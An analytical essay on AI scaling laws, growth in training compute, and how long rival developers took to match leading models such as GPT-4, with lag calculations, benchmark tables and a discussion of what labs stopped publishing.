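Developers can use a scaling law to plan when to train larger models if they know how fast their compute budgets will grow. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that frontier training compute was growing about fourfold a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives a newer estimate of fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate a hundredfold increase takes a little under three years, roughly the time between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Training costs have grown more slowly, at 3.5 times a year, because each generation of chips does more computation per dollar.

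Anthropic published a similar expectation in *Core views on AI safety* (2023). It argued that training runs still cost far less than projects such as the Hubble Space Telescope, which left plenty of room to spend more. It expected compute for the largest models to grow about a thousandfold in five years, or about fourfold a year. The forecast covered the whole industry, and anyone who accepted the scaling laws could use it to guess how large competitors' models would be by a given year.

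However, several very large models failed to clearly beat smaller ones. Epoch AI noted in September 2025 that most leading models released since GPT-4 had used less than three times its compute, even though compute for the largest training runs was growing fivefold a year. A developer that expected the best model of 2025 to use a hundred times GPT-4's compute would have greatly overestimated it.

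Developers also plan for better methods. In Amodei's example, a method with a compute multiplier of 2 lets a model solve 40 per cent of the coding tasks for $5 million instead of $10 million. He says every frontier company finds many multipliers of about 1.2, some of about 2 and an occasional one of about 10, and spends the savings on a smarter model instead of a cheaper one. He guessed that these gains and better hardware together multiplied the effective compute a dollar buys by about four each year. Multiplied by 3.5 for rising budgets, that gives growth in effective compute of about 14 times a year. Epoch AI's figures of fivefold annual growth in compute and threefold annual progress in algorithms give 15 times. The agreement is partly luck, since Epoch AI's range for algorithms alone is two to six times a year.

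Amodei used the same arithmetic to judge DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that had reported spending about $6 million on the final training run of its V3 model, far less than American companies spent on theirs. He reasoned that, with costs falling fourfold a year, a model about half as far along the curve as the leading American models of a year earlier could cost an eighth as much and still be on trend. Amodei was arguing for tighter limits on chip sales to China and had reason to play down DeepSeek's achievement, but the example shows how an executive can use a trend line to decide whether a rival has found something new.

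Developers now commit much of their spending long before they forecast any particular training run. A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, so a developer has to commit to a site before it has settled the design of the model it will train there or trained the small models needed for a forecast. Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in April 2026 to spend more than $100 billion over ten years on up to five gigawatts of Amazon's computing capacity, while OpenAI was telling investors that its own capacity gave it an advantage over Anthropic. By October, Anthropic had committed roughly $800 billion to compute, about six times its cash on hand, as Mowshowitz worked out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) from the company's filing to sell shares to the public. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*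 (2026) notes that the cost of plans on this scale goes well beyond the leading developers' current profits.

These sums cover much more than training runs, including the cost of running models for customers. Final training runs are a small part even of research spending. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, with 9.6 per cent going to the final runs of models it released. The rest went on experiments, artificial training data and unreleased models. Z.ai and MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies, spent 12.3 and 22.6 per cent on final runs.

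A company that can learn from the leaders should be able to skip some experiments and put a larger share of its money into the final run. MiniMax's higher share fits this, but Z.ai's does not, and leaving out MiniMax's video models would also bring its share down to about 12 per cent. Three cases are too few to show how much money published research saves a follower. They do show that a public curve directly affects only a minor part of the research budget, because it helps mostly with the size and shape of the final run.

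Rivals' budgets also grow at different rates. In late 2026, Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. If one company's spending grows fourfold a year and another's grows threefold, the first company's spending rises 2.4-fold relative to the second's over three years. That is more than most developers stood to gain from DeepMind's 2022 correction.

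### A low-risk way to invest

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who helped build GPT-3, explained why companies planned this way in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Patel, published as *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He said companies loved the pretraining recipe because it was "a very low-risk way of investing". Managers knew that buying more data and chips would produce a better result, while paying for research meant hoping that the researchers would come up with something. Companies also didn't have to choose which data to use for pretraining, as they do with later methods, because they used all of it.

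Sutskever claimed that scaling had "sucked out all the air in the room" and left everyone doing the same thing, with more companies than ideas. If that is right, the shared curve made rivals' plans similar in more than model size, because it also drew money away from unusual projects that might have set one company apart. Sutskever thinks this period lasted from 2020, when the scaling laws and GPT-3 arrived, to about 2025, when runs had become so large that making them a hundred times larger would no longer transform the results.

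Sutskever has an interest in this view. Safe Superintelligence, the company he founded after leaving OpenAI, had raised $3 billion, far less than its largest rivals, and needs new ideas to matter more than scale. But few people had a closer view of how OpenAI made its decisions. His account of the cause is weaker. Managers may copy a rival's successful project because copying is safe for them personally, whether or not anyone has published a curve. Sutskever also names the scaling laws and GPT-3 together without separating their effects.

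### Why rich companies waited

If publishing scaling results had been enough to prompt developers to build very large language models, Google, Microsoft and Baidu could have started in 2018, soon after Baidu's paper. But their dense models of more than 100 billion parameters all came after GPT-3.

The curves looked discouraging. Halving the loss would take almost 40,000 times as much text on Baidu's slope for word prediction, and about a million times as much compute on OpenAI's. A sensible manager could have read either paper and decided that language models were a poor use of money. Scaling was attractive only to someone who already believed that small reductions in loss would bring large gains in ability, which neither paper had demonstrated.

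Google Brain, then Google's main AI research group, and DeepMind both had more money and staff than OpenAI. The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen argued in a 2020 essay, *The Scaling Hypothesis*, that they lacked OpenAI's belief in scaling. OpenAI bet that a simple design would keep improving as it grew. In Branwen's account, Google Brain was too focused on practical, short-term work to make such an expensive bet, while DeepMind expected to reach general intelligence by finding the right algorithms and assembling them piece by piece. Branwen was an outsider inferring the organisations' motives from what they published, but DeepMind's own Gopher paper later fit this account by crediting GPT-3 with showing that the predicted gains were real.

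Amodei gives a similar account as an insider. He told the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, that a group at OpenAI was among the first to recognise the scaling laws in 2019 and 2020. This alone would prove little, because people tend to remember themselves as early believers. Anthropic was more specific in 2023, when it said that its founders had worked out the scaling laws in 2019, while still at OpenAI, and that the results partly justified the effort to train GPT-3. In the clearest known case of a scaling law leading to a budget, the team was therefore acting on its own measurements, which it had before the paper came out.

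Unlike the papers, GPT-3 showed other companies that the trend continued to a much larger model and that lower loss brought useful abilities, such as doing arithmetic and picking up a new task from a few examples. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, added evidence that huge numbers of people would use such a model, and companies reacted far more strongly to that than to any paper. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, after the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Not all of the surge reflects new demand, because the H100, a much faster chip, was reaching customers at the same time.

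Publishing the scaling laws probably mattered most between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. A company could have copied GPT-3 without a scaling law, and several nearly did. To justify going well beyond it before there was much revenue, a company needed a reason to expect the next model to be better, and the published curves were the best reason available. Rich companies could have measured the curves themselves at a small fraction of the cost of a large run, as OpenAI had, so keeping the papers secret might have delayed those companies by months. The papers could have made a bigger difference to investors and executives, who could not judge an in-house experiment but could see that several laboratories had found the same pattern.

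### The comparison with Moore's law

The chip industry is a famous precedent for planning around a shared curve. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling about every year and predicted that this would continue. In 1975 he revised the rate to about every two years. Chipmakers came to treat the prediction as a schedule. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, in *Knowing Machines* (1996), used Moore's law as an example of a trend that lasts partly because engineers and managers expect it to last. A chipmaker that believed its competitors would double on time had to spend enough to keep up, and together these decisions made the forecast come true.

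AI developers have behaved in much the same way. Each expects the others to train a much larger model within a few years and buys the chips to match them, which helps produce the growth that everyone predicted. Altman compared the two trends, noting that Moore's law changed the world with a doubling every 18 months, while the price of a given level of AI was falling tenfold every year.

In the early 1990s the main American semiconductor trade association began publishing a formal roadmap, and its counterparts in Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan joined before the end of the decade. Engineers from competing companies sat on the roadmap's committees and agreed on the dimensions and performance that chips would need in each coming year. They also listed the problems that nobody yet knew how to solve, so that equipment makers could start work on them. The last edition appeared in 2016. AI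 developers have never had a joint body that sets targets for loss or compute, and since GPT-4 the leading companies have mostly kept the size of their models secret from one another.

That difference may matter less than it seems, because chipmakers had followed Moore's law for more than 25 years before the first roadmap. A more important difference is that Moore's law has time on its horizontal axis, so every chipmaker that believed it had the same deadline, whereas a scaling law has compute on that axis. Moore's law also made each component cheaper, while each step along a scaling curve costs more than the last. In 2024 Epoch AI judged that training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times GPT-4's, would be feasible by 2030, but only if companies were willing to invest hundreds of billions of dollars. It identified electricity as the first likely limit.

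Chip supply is more likely than the published curves to put rival developers on the same schedule. Training compute for the largest models has been growing twice as fast as the capacity of the chips sold each quarter, which cannot go on indefinitely. Epoch AI expects the leading companies' growth to depend more on total chip production once they use a much larger share of the world's AI chips. Spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year. New chips also arrive in generations. Performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as NVIDIA's Blackwell chips came to make up most new spending. Companies that buy from NVIDIA can all get that improvement at about the same time, while Google, which designs its own chips, depends much less on NVIDIA's schedule.

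## How close a shared curve should keep rivals, and how close they were

Companies that buy the same chips and plan with the same curve can still be far apart because one has more money or spends it sooner. Anyone can use a scaling law to convert a difference in compute into a lag in months and compare that lag with release dates. The best test is GPT-4, which was well ahead of anything else on the market when OpenAI released it in March 2023. The other large developers took one to two years to match it.

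### The lag that a shared curve predicts

Hoffmann and colleagues published exponents of 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for tokens. When a developer splits its compute optimally, the loss from limited parameters and the loss from limited text shrink at the same rate, so excess loss falls as compute to the power −(0.34 × 0.28)/(0.34 + 0.28), or about −0.15. Doubling compute cuts excess loss by about 10 per cent, and a tenfold increase cuts it by about 30 per cent. Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the constants to the same runs. Their values give a slightly steeper exponent of −0.18, with cuts of 12 and 34 per cent.

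Now suppose that a leader and a rival are on the same curve, that the leader has r times the rival's effective compute, and that both companies' effective compute grows g-fold a year. The rival will match the leader's present loss once its own effective compute has grown by a factor of r. That takes t years, where gᵗ = r, so

lag in years = ln r / ln g

| Leader's effective compute ÷ rival's | Rival's excess loss ÷ leader's | Lag if effective compute grows fourfold a year | Lag if it grows twelvefold a year |
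|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.03 | 1.6 months | 0.9 months |
| 2 | 1.11 | 6 months | 3.3 months |
| 3 | 1.18 | 9.5 months | 5.3 months |
| 10 | 1.41 | 20 months | 11 months |

The formula for the lag does not include the scaling exponent. A steeper curve would make the rival's model worse relative to the leader's, but it would not change how long the rival needs to reach the leader's present level. Publishing a curve can therefore shorten the lag only indirectly, for instance by persuading a rival to spend more, which lowers r.

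Training compute alone grows roughly fourfold a year. The twelvefold figure also includes methods that improve threefold a year, and it holds only if the rival gets those improvements as fast as the leader does. If the leader keeps its best methods to itself, the rival's effective compute grows more slowly and r widens.

Private compute multipliers change r directly. A leader with twice the chips and a private method that multiplies its effective compute by 1.5 has three times its rival's effective compute, so at twelvefold growth its lead is 5.3 months instead of 3.3. If instead the rival has a private method that doubles its effective compute, the lead disappears. Among the multipliers Amodei described, one of 1.2 adds less than a month of lead at that growth rate, and one of 10 adds 11 months. DeepMind's 2022 correction was equivalent to 1.6 to 2.9 times the compute, or two to five months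 of lead.

### When a small gap looks like a large one

Customers notice what a model can do, and a modest gap in loss can mean that one model has an important ability and another lacks it. In experiments by Du's group, models did no better than guessing on four tests until their loss fell to about 2.2. That threshold came from different text from curve A in the earlier worked example, but it can be applied to the curve as an illustration. A leader that trained with 4 × 10²¹ FLOP would have a loss of 2.19, and a rival with half the compute would have a loss of 2.24. Only the leader's model would do better than guessing, although the losses differ by little more than 2 per cent.

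At fourfold growth the rival would have enough compute to cross the threshold after about four and a half months. But developers train very large models only occasionally. A rival that had just finished a run and planned its next for a year later would lack the ability for that whole year.

When two rival companies' models both score near the maximum on a test, one company may appear to have no lead even if it has ten times the other's compute.

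### How long rivals took to match GPT-4

Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI set the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. A ten-point gap should mean the same anywhere on the scale. The table shows each developer's first model to score at least as high as the original GPT-4, up to the end of 2024. The scores come from Epoch AI's September 2026 data, and most of the compute estimates come from its list of very large models.

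| Developer | Model | Release of the version scored | Months after GPT-4 | ECI | Estimated training compute (10²⁵ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0 | 126.2 | 2.1 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 12 | 126.5 | 1.6 |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro | May 2024 | 14 | 127.2 | 1.6 |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 16 | 129.0 | 3.8 |
| Mistral AI | Mistral Large 2 | July 2024 | 16 | 127.5 | 2.1 |
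| Alibaba | Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 18 | 129.1 | 0.8 |
| xAI | Grok-2 | December 2024 | 21 | 130.8 | 3.0 |
| Microsoft | Phi-4 | December 2024 | 21 | 131.0 | no estimate |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 21 | 133.1 | about 0.4 |

The DeepSeek figure is Epoch AI's estimate for R1, a later model that DeepSeek built on V3. Epoch AI did not score the earlier versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google released in February 2024, or of Grok-2, which xAI released in August 2024.

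User rankings show much the same pattern. In *Things we learned about LLMs in 2024*, the software developer Simon Willison recalled that in December 2023 no laboratory other than OpenAI had produced anything better than GPT-4. A year later, 18 organisations had models that ranked above the original GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which people compare two models' answers without knowing which models wrote them.

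A comparison from early 2023 is evidence against the roadmap claim. Meta released LLaMA less than three weeks before OpenAI released GPT-4. Meta had followed the Chinchilla rule for dividing compute, but its largest model used about 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly 1/38 of GPT-4's estimated compute. LLaMA scored 109.7. The shared curve had led the two companies to similar ratios of text to parameters, if OpenAI had also adopted the rule by then, but they used very different amounts of compute.

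For r = 38, the formula predicts a lag of 2.6 years at fourfold annual growth and about 18 months at twelvefold. Meta took 16 months, which is close to the second figure mostly by coincidence. It increased the compute of its largest run about seventyfold in 17 months, far faster than the industry trend, and ended up using 1.8 times as much as GPT-4. So Meta caught up by using more compute, with little sign of a gain from better methods. This may be partly because it chose a dense design over a mixture of experts to keep training stable.

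Google is a harder case for the formula. It had more chips and money than OpenAI, but two months after GPT-4 came out, its best model was PaLM 2, which scored 114.7. A forecast based on each company's resources would have put Google level or ahead. The formula depends on the compute used in a training run, and a company with a large budget can still choose a small run.

If everyone's methods improve threefold a year, a model that matches GPT-4 should need about 35 per cent of GPT-4's compute after 12 months and about 14 per cent after 21 months. DeepSeek used about 19 per cent and reached a higher score, so it was roughly on the trend. Alibaba used about twice as much compute as the trend implies, Meta eight times as much and xAI about ten times, though Meta and xAI both scored a few points above GPT-4. The companies that matched GPT-4 evidently did not all have the same methods, even if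 they had read the same papers.

Comparing compute with test scores for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro would be circular, because Epoch AI estimated their compute from their test scores. When Epoch AI tried this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimate for DeepSeek's V2 model was 4.6 times the true figure. These errors partly reflect how much more some developers get from the same compute.

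GPT-4's score is uncertain too. Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval runs from 120.8 to 130.1, and a second version that OpenAI released in June 2023 scored 121.9. Measured against that lower score, DeepSeek's lag falls from 21 months to 14 and Meta's from 16 to 13, while Anthropic's and Google's stay the same. Anthropic's lead over the other followers is therefore much less certain than the followers' delay of a year or more behind OpenAI.

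### How far GPT-4's scale spread

By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models that probably took at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train, about half of GPT-4's compute. They came from 12 developers, including six of the nine companies in the table as well as ByteDance, Huawei and the oil company Aramco. Another 22 models might have passed that level. Epoch AI rated its compute estimate as highly precise for only nine of the 33, so the count could be well off. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V3 matched GPT-4 with less than 10²⁵ FLOP, so they are not on the list.

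Fewer developers kept up with the largest run. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) found that, since 2010, a median of three notable models a year used more than a tenth of the largest run's compute. By the lag formula, such models were up to 20 months behind the leader if compute grew fourfold a year. The first model above 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025, nearly two years after GPT-4. Epoch AI then expected around 30 such models by the start of 2027, with low and high scenarios of 10 and 80.

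Scale alone did not give a developer the lead. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, used perhaps 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to a speculative estimate by Epoch AI, against 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, released a month later. With 7.6 times OpenAI's compute, xAI should have been ten months ahead at twelvefold annual growth. But GPT-5 scored 150, against 146.9 for Grok 4. If the estimates are roughly right, OpenAI's advantage in methods, data and later training outweighed a sevenfold disadvantage in compute.

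Transformer describes a similar case in which OpenAI had the larger model. An analyst at Epoch AI believed that OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4.5 had the higher ECI, 137.6 against 134.3, but a developer hoping to sell a coding assistant would have cared more about the coding result.

### The gaps from 2024 to 2026

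After Claude 3 Opus narrowly overtook GPT-4, the lead changed often. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that it had changed hands 17 times by mid-2026, and that the median model led for about seven weeks. GPT-4 held the longest lead, and o1, OpenAI's first full reasoning model, held the second-longest, at a little over three months, according to Epoch AI.

Counting models makes the competition look closer than counting companies does. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, 17 models took the lead after GPT-4, but only nine displaced another company's model, and the other eight were OpenAI models replacing OpenAI's own. OpenAI led without a break for more than six months from September 2024, seven months from April 2025 and six months from December 2025. Between Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and its Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, OpenAI held the top score about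 80 per cent of the time.

The table shows how many months each rival took to match three OpenAI models on the same index.

| Developer | GPT-4 (March 2023) | o1 (December 2024) | GPT-5 (August 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 14 | 3 | 3 |
| Anthropic | 12 | 5 | 4 |
| xAI | 21 | 7 | 6 |
| Alibaba | 18 | 7 | 9 |
| Meta | 16 | 16 | 8 |
| DeepSeek | 21 | 9 | 12 |

Anthropic's four-month lag behind GPT-5 is based on counting Claude Opus 4.5's score of 149.97 as a match for 150. If a match required a full 150, the lag would be six months, because Anthropic's next stronger model came out in February 2026.

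Google and Anthropic closed most of the gap after GPT-4, but some of the narrowing would have happened even if they had not gained on the leader in effective compute. Epoch AI found that the top score rose by about 6 points a year for ordinary models and by 14 points a year after reasoning models appeared in September 2024. If a point always represents the same proportional increase in effective compute, a rival whose effective compute stayed a fixed fraction of the leader's would have seen its lag shrink by a factor of 2.3. Google's lag would have fallen from 14 months to six, and Anthropic's from 12 to five. The actual lags were three to five months, so faster progress at the frontier accounts for most of the change.

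The remaining difference is about as small as release dates can show. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous blogger scaling01, explains that companies release models at intervals, so a rival's new model rarely has the same score as an earlier one from the leader. An analyst can measure the gap from the leader's model that scored just below the rival's, which overstates it, or from the one that scored just above, which understates it. The blogger prefers fitting smooth lines to both companies' results. The table's lags start from models that the rival had matched or passed, so they are probably a little too long.

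The time between releases can make rivals look further apart than they are. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) examined eight leading developers on 24 benchmarks and found that each typically advanced about every three months, with an average of 3.4. If two equally capable companies each released a model every 3.4 months, at unrelated times, they would appear 1.7 months apart on average. A measured gap of three months could therefore mean a real lead of only a few weeks.

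Published scores also change, because Epoch AI refits the index when new results arrive. In one version of its data from mid-2026, GPT-5.5 Pro led Claude Fable 5 by 161.3 to 161.0. By September, Claude Fable 5 led by 162.5 to 161.7. Claude Fable 5's 90 per cent interval was more than six points wide, equivalent to over five months of progress at the recent rate.

Even allowing for that uncertainty, the field was closer together in August 2026 than in 2023. The best models from Google, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot scored between 155 and 157. At a pace of 14 points a year, that put them roughly four to six months behind Claude Fable 5. OpenAI was less than a point behind Fable 5. In November, the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) placed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second on a different index, just behind Anthropic's newest model.

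How close rivals seem depends on whether one measures the gap in test scores or in months. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* concludes that the gap between top models is shrinking and that the gap between the best American and Chinese models has almost closed. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months, and that models anyone can download have trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026. Both accounts can be right, because a company seven months behind may score almost as well as the leader on tests that the best models have nearly mastered.

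### Planning a step or catching up with it

Rivals may release similar models at similar times because each planned a similar training run in advance, or because one company showed what was possible and the others hurried to match it. Only the first explanation would support the claim that scaling laws served as a shared roadmap. Release dates alone rarely distinguish the two, since both can produce a gap of a few months.

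*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on how countries might agree to slow AI development, distinguishes calendar lag, the time since the leader was where the follower is now, from catch-up time, how long the leader could stop and still stay ahead. In the simple formula they are equal, because both companies' effective compute grows at the same rate. They differ if part of the follower's progress comes from copying the leader. Once the leader stops, the follower has nothing new to copy and slows down, so its catch-up time is longer than its calendar lag.

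*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) cites estimates by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, but that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader halted. For a six-month lag, that would mean the rival's effective compute grows about 3.5-fold a year while the leader's grows twelvefold. Copying is one possible reason, though the rival may also have fewer chips or get less help from AI in its own research. The estimate concerns countries, and nobody has published a comparable one for companies.

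Every rival that matched GPT-4 had time to do so in reaction to its release. According to leaked data that Transformer cites, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 of NVIDIA's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. It finished training in August 2022 and released the model seven months later. A rival that started from nothing on the day of release, with the chips already installed, would have needed ten months if it took as long over training and testing. Claude 3 Opus came out almost 12 months after GPT-4, and the other models that matched GPT-4 came later.

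Other evidence suggests that at least two rivals had started planning earlier. In April 2023 the news site TechCrunch reported that Anthropic was telling investors about a future model that would need about 10²⁵ FLOP. The report appeared less than a month after GPT-4's release, and OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's compute, so Anthropic had probably chosen the scale from its own forecasts. Google announced in May 2023 that its Gemini model was already in training. The two companies probably did not make these plans purely in response to GPT-4, although both had seen ChatGPT succeed several months before.

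xAI is the clearest case of catching up. The company did not publicly launch until July 2023, four months after GPT-4's release, and by the end of 2024 it had matched GPT-4's score. It had the published papers, but it also knew that a model of roughly that kind would work and that people would pay for it. Meta's seventyfold increase in compute may be another such case. Nobody extending Meta's earlier runs at the industry's usual rate would have planned an increase that large so soon.

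Rivals caught up fastest on a step that the 2020 and 2022 papers did not cover, reinforcement learning on a pretrained model. OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 passed the preview's score a little over four months later. Companies started this training at different times and could apply it to base models they already had instead of waiting for a new pretraining run. Their speed shows that companies can stay close without a published pretraining curve to plan from, although they still needed good base models, which came from years of scaling.

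### Other things the rivals shared

Several other explanations fit the same dates. Most of the companies bought NVIDIA's chips, and the arrival of the H100 would by itself put many GPT-4-sized runs in late 2023 and 2024. Researchers who changed jobs took unpublished knowledge with them. Developers also tune models for the same benchmarks, which can make scores converge faster than abilities. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of openly available models do this more. A company can also train on text written by a stronger model, as Microsoft did when it used GPT-4-family models to write some of Phi-4's training data.

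Release dates and test scores can't separate the effect of the published curves from these other influences, because all of them reached the same companies over the same two years. Every developer in the GPT-4 table had access to the papers, so no comparable group had the chips and the staff but not the scaling laws. Companies that lacked one of the other advantages differed in too many other ways to be a useful comparison. The Chinese developers, for example, worked under American limits on chip exports, but they were also newer to very large training runs and had different training text and customers.

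Release dates are also a poor guide to when a company reached a given level of capability internally. OpenAI held GPT-4 for seven months before releasing it, and rivals seldom disclose when they finish training. Two models released three months apart could have finished training on the same day or six months apart.

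## What developers stopped publishing and what stayed public

Between May 2020 and March 2023, OpenAI went from publishing most of the recipe for its largest model to publishing almost none of it. The GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, listed the number of layers, width, batch size and learning rate for all eight sizes of the model, along with the mixture of training text. It also plotted loss against compute for those models and six tiny ones, the smallest with 100,000 parameters.

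| Source of text | Tokens available (billions) | Share of training mix | Times the model read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, filtered | 410 | 60% | 0.44 |
| WebText2 | 19 | 22% | 2.9 |
| Books1 | 12 | 8% | 1.9 |
| Books2 | 55 | 8% | 0.43 |
| Wikipedia | 3 | 3% | 3.4 |

WebText2, a set of pages that OpenAI collected by following links, held less than 4 per cent of the available tokens but supplied 22 per cent of the mix. A rival reading the table learned which text OpenAI thought was best and how often a model could usefully reread it. OpenAI also reported that a bug in its filter had left some test questions in the training text, and that retraining the model would have cost too much. It withheld some details, such as the contents of the two book collections, which it described only as internet-based.

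DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla paper gave the constants of its scaling formula, the model's size, and the number of tokens it was trained on. It left out the individual losses used to fit the formula, so Epoch AI had to read them off a chart.

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* omitted the model's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method, nearly everything OpenAI had listed for GPT-3. OpenAI cited competition and the safety implications of such large models. Both are reasons to withhold details, so outsiders can't tell which mattered more. OpenAI also planned to share further details with third parties who could advise it on weighing these reasons against the scientific value of openness.

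OpenAI published the equation for its loss forecast without the three constants. Its chart plots compute as a fraction of GPT-4's total, which doesn't change the curve's exponent or floor, so a reader could estimate both. But the reader couldn't work out how many operations it takes to reach a given loss, which a rival needs to know to set a budget.

Google had begun restricting publication a month earlier. In February 2023 Jeff Dean, who led its AI research, told staff to hold off sharing their work with the outside world, according to a Washington Post report quoted on Slashdot (2023). In April 2025 the Financial Times reported stricter rules at Google DeepMind, citing seven current and former scientists who described new vetting and bureaucracy meant to protect the company's edge (The Next Web, *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). *Google’s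 DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) reports that researchers now needed several approvals to publish and had to hold certain papers back for six months.

Delaying publication by six months gives a developer a modest advantage. If methods improve threefold a year, a rival that got every improvement six months late would have a little under 60 per cent of the effective compute of an equally rich company that got them at once. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, the rival would be less than three months behind. DeepMind's embargo sets rivals back less than this, since they also have their own methods and other people's papers.

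The wider trend is harder to measure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions about what they disclose. The index's average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. Training data and training compute were among the topics companies disclosed least about. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31.

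Part of the fall occurred because the team rewrote the index's questions for 2025 and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. But some companies did stop disclosing facts they had once published. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed that it had used 6 × 10²³ FLOP to train its model, and in 2025 it gave no figure. None of the 100 questions covers the exponent of a scaling law or the size of a compute multiplier, so the index doesn't track some of the facts that a rival would most like to have.

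### The missing pieces

Scaling exponents are the easiest of the unpublished details to replace, since a company can measure its own with small training runs. Data mixtures take more work because each change to the mix needs its own test. Compute multipliers can matter much more, and Amodei described occasional tenfold gains.

Accounts of failed runs may be the greatest loss for a newcomer. Suppose a company tries ten ideas and one works. A rival that learns which one needs to run only one experiment instead of ten. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI used 90 per cent of its 2024 research compute outside its final runs, and much of that must have gone on ideas that failed. Meta was unusually open about its troubles in 2022, when it released the logbook of its OPT-175B run, in which hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts.

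### What a newcomer can still read

Scaling research continued, but different people published it. A 2024 study of multiple-choice tests by Schaeffer and colleagues cites 16 papers on how pretraining performance scales. Seven of the 13 dated 2022 or earlier came from OpenAI, Google, DeepMind or Anthropic, but none of the three later ones did. The list is not a systematic survey and stops in 2024, but it fits the companies' behaviour. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it had focused on releasing safety-oriented research, and neither it nor OpenAI published loss curves for its commercial models again until late 2026.

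DeepSeek and Meta filled some of the gap in 2024 with measurements from their own series of increasingly large models. Academic and non-profit groups found the errors in the 2020 and 2022 laws. Other groups released families of models for this kind of research. Pythia has eight models of 70 million to 12 billion parameters, each trained on 300 billion tokens, with saved copies from several points in training. Cerebras-GPT has seven models of up to 13 billion parameters, trained at about 20 tokens per parameter as a scaling study. A newcomer can fit a rough law to these models without training anything.

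Developers that release their models' weights, or parameters, also make the models' size public, since anyone who downloads a model can count its parameters. Many report the number of training tokens too. Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and is the largest open-weight model, according to scaling01. In data from May 2026, Epoch AI estimates training compute for most leading open models but gives no figure for most closed ones, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The table compares some of the open models with GPT-4.

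| Model | Developer | Release | Estimated training compute (10²⁴ FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (closed) | OpenAI | March 2023 | 21 | 126.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated | DeepSeek | May 2025 | 4.0 | 142.2 |
| Qwen3-235B, updated | Alibaba | July 2025 | 4.8 | 145.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | August 2025 | 4.9 | 140.8 |
| GLM-4.7 | Z.ai | December 2025 | 4.4 | 144.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | January 2026 | 5.8 | 148.2 |

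Five developers trained these open models within nine months of one another, and the largest run used only 1.5 times the compute of the smallest. The roadmap claim predicts this kind of similarity, but it could also arise because four of the five are Chinese companies under the same American chip limits, and each could read the others' reports. All the open models scored far above GPT-4 with about a quarter of its compute or less, so companies outside the closed frontier evidently had good methods, including better training after pretraining.

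Open models also show how far practice has moved from the published rule. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the ratio of training tokens to active parameters has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022, and by August 2025 recent models had about 20 times the ratio that Hoffmann's team recommended, or about 400 tokens per parameter instead of 20. Newcomers can see this shift, so they don't have to work out alone that the 2022 rule suits models that will get little use.

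Developers mostly keep their training text private, even when they release model weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked 16 notable open releases against the Open Source Initiative's definition and found that none included the data recipe the definition requires.

### The price of a private curve

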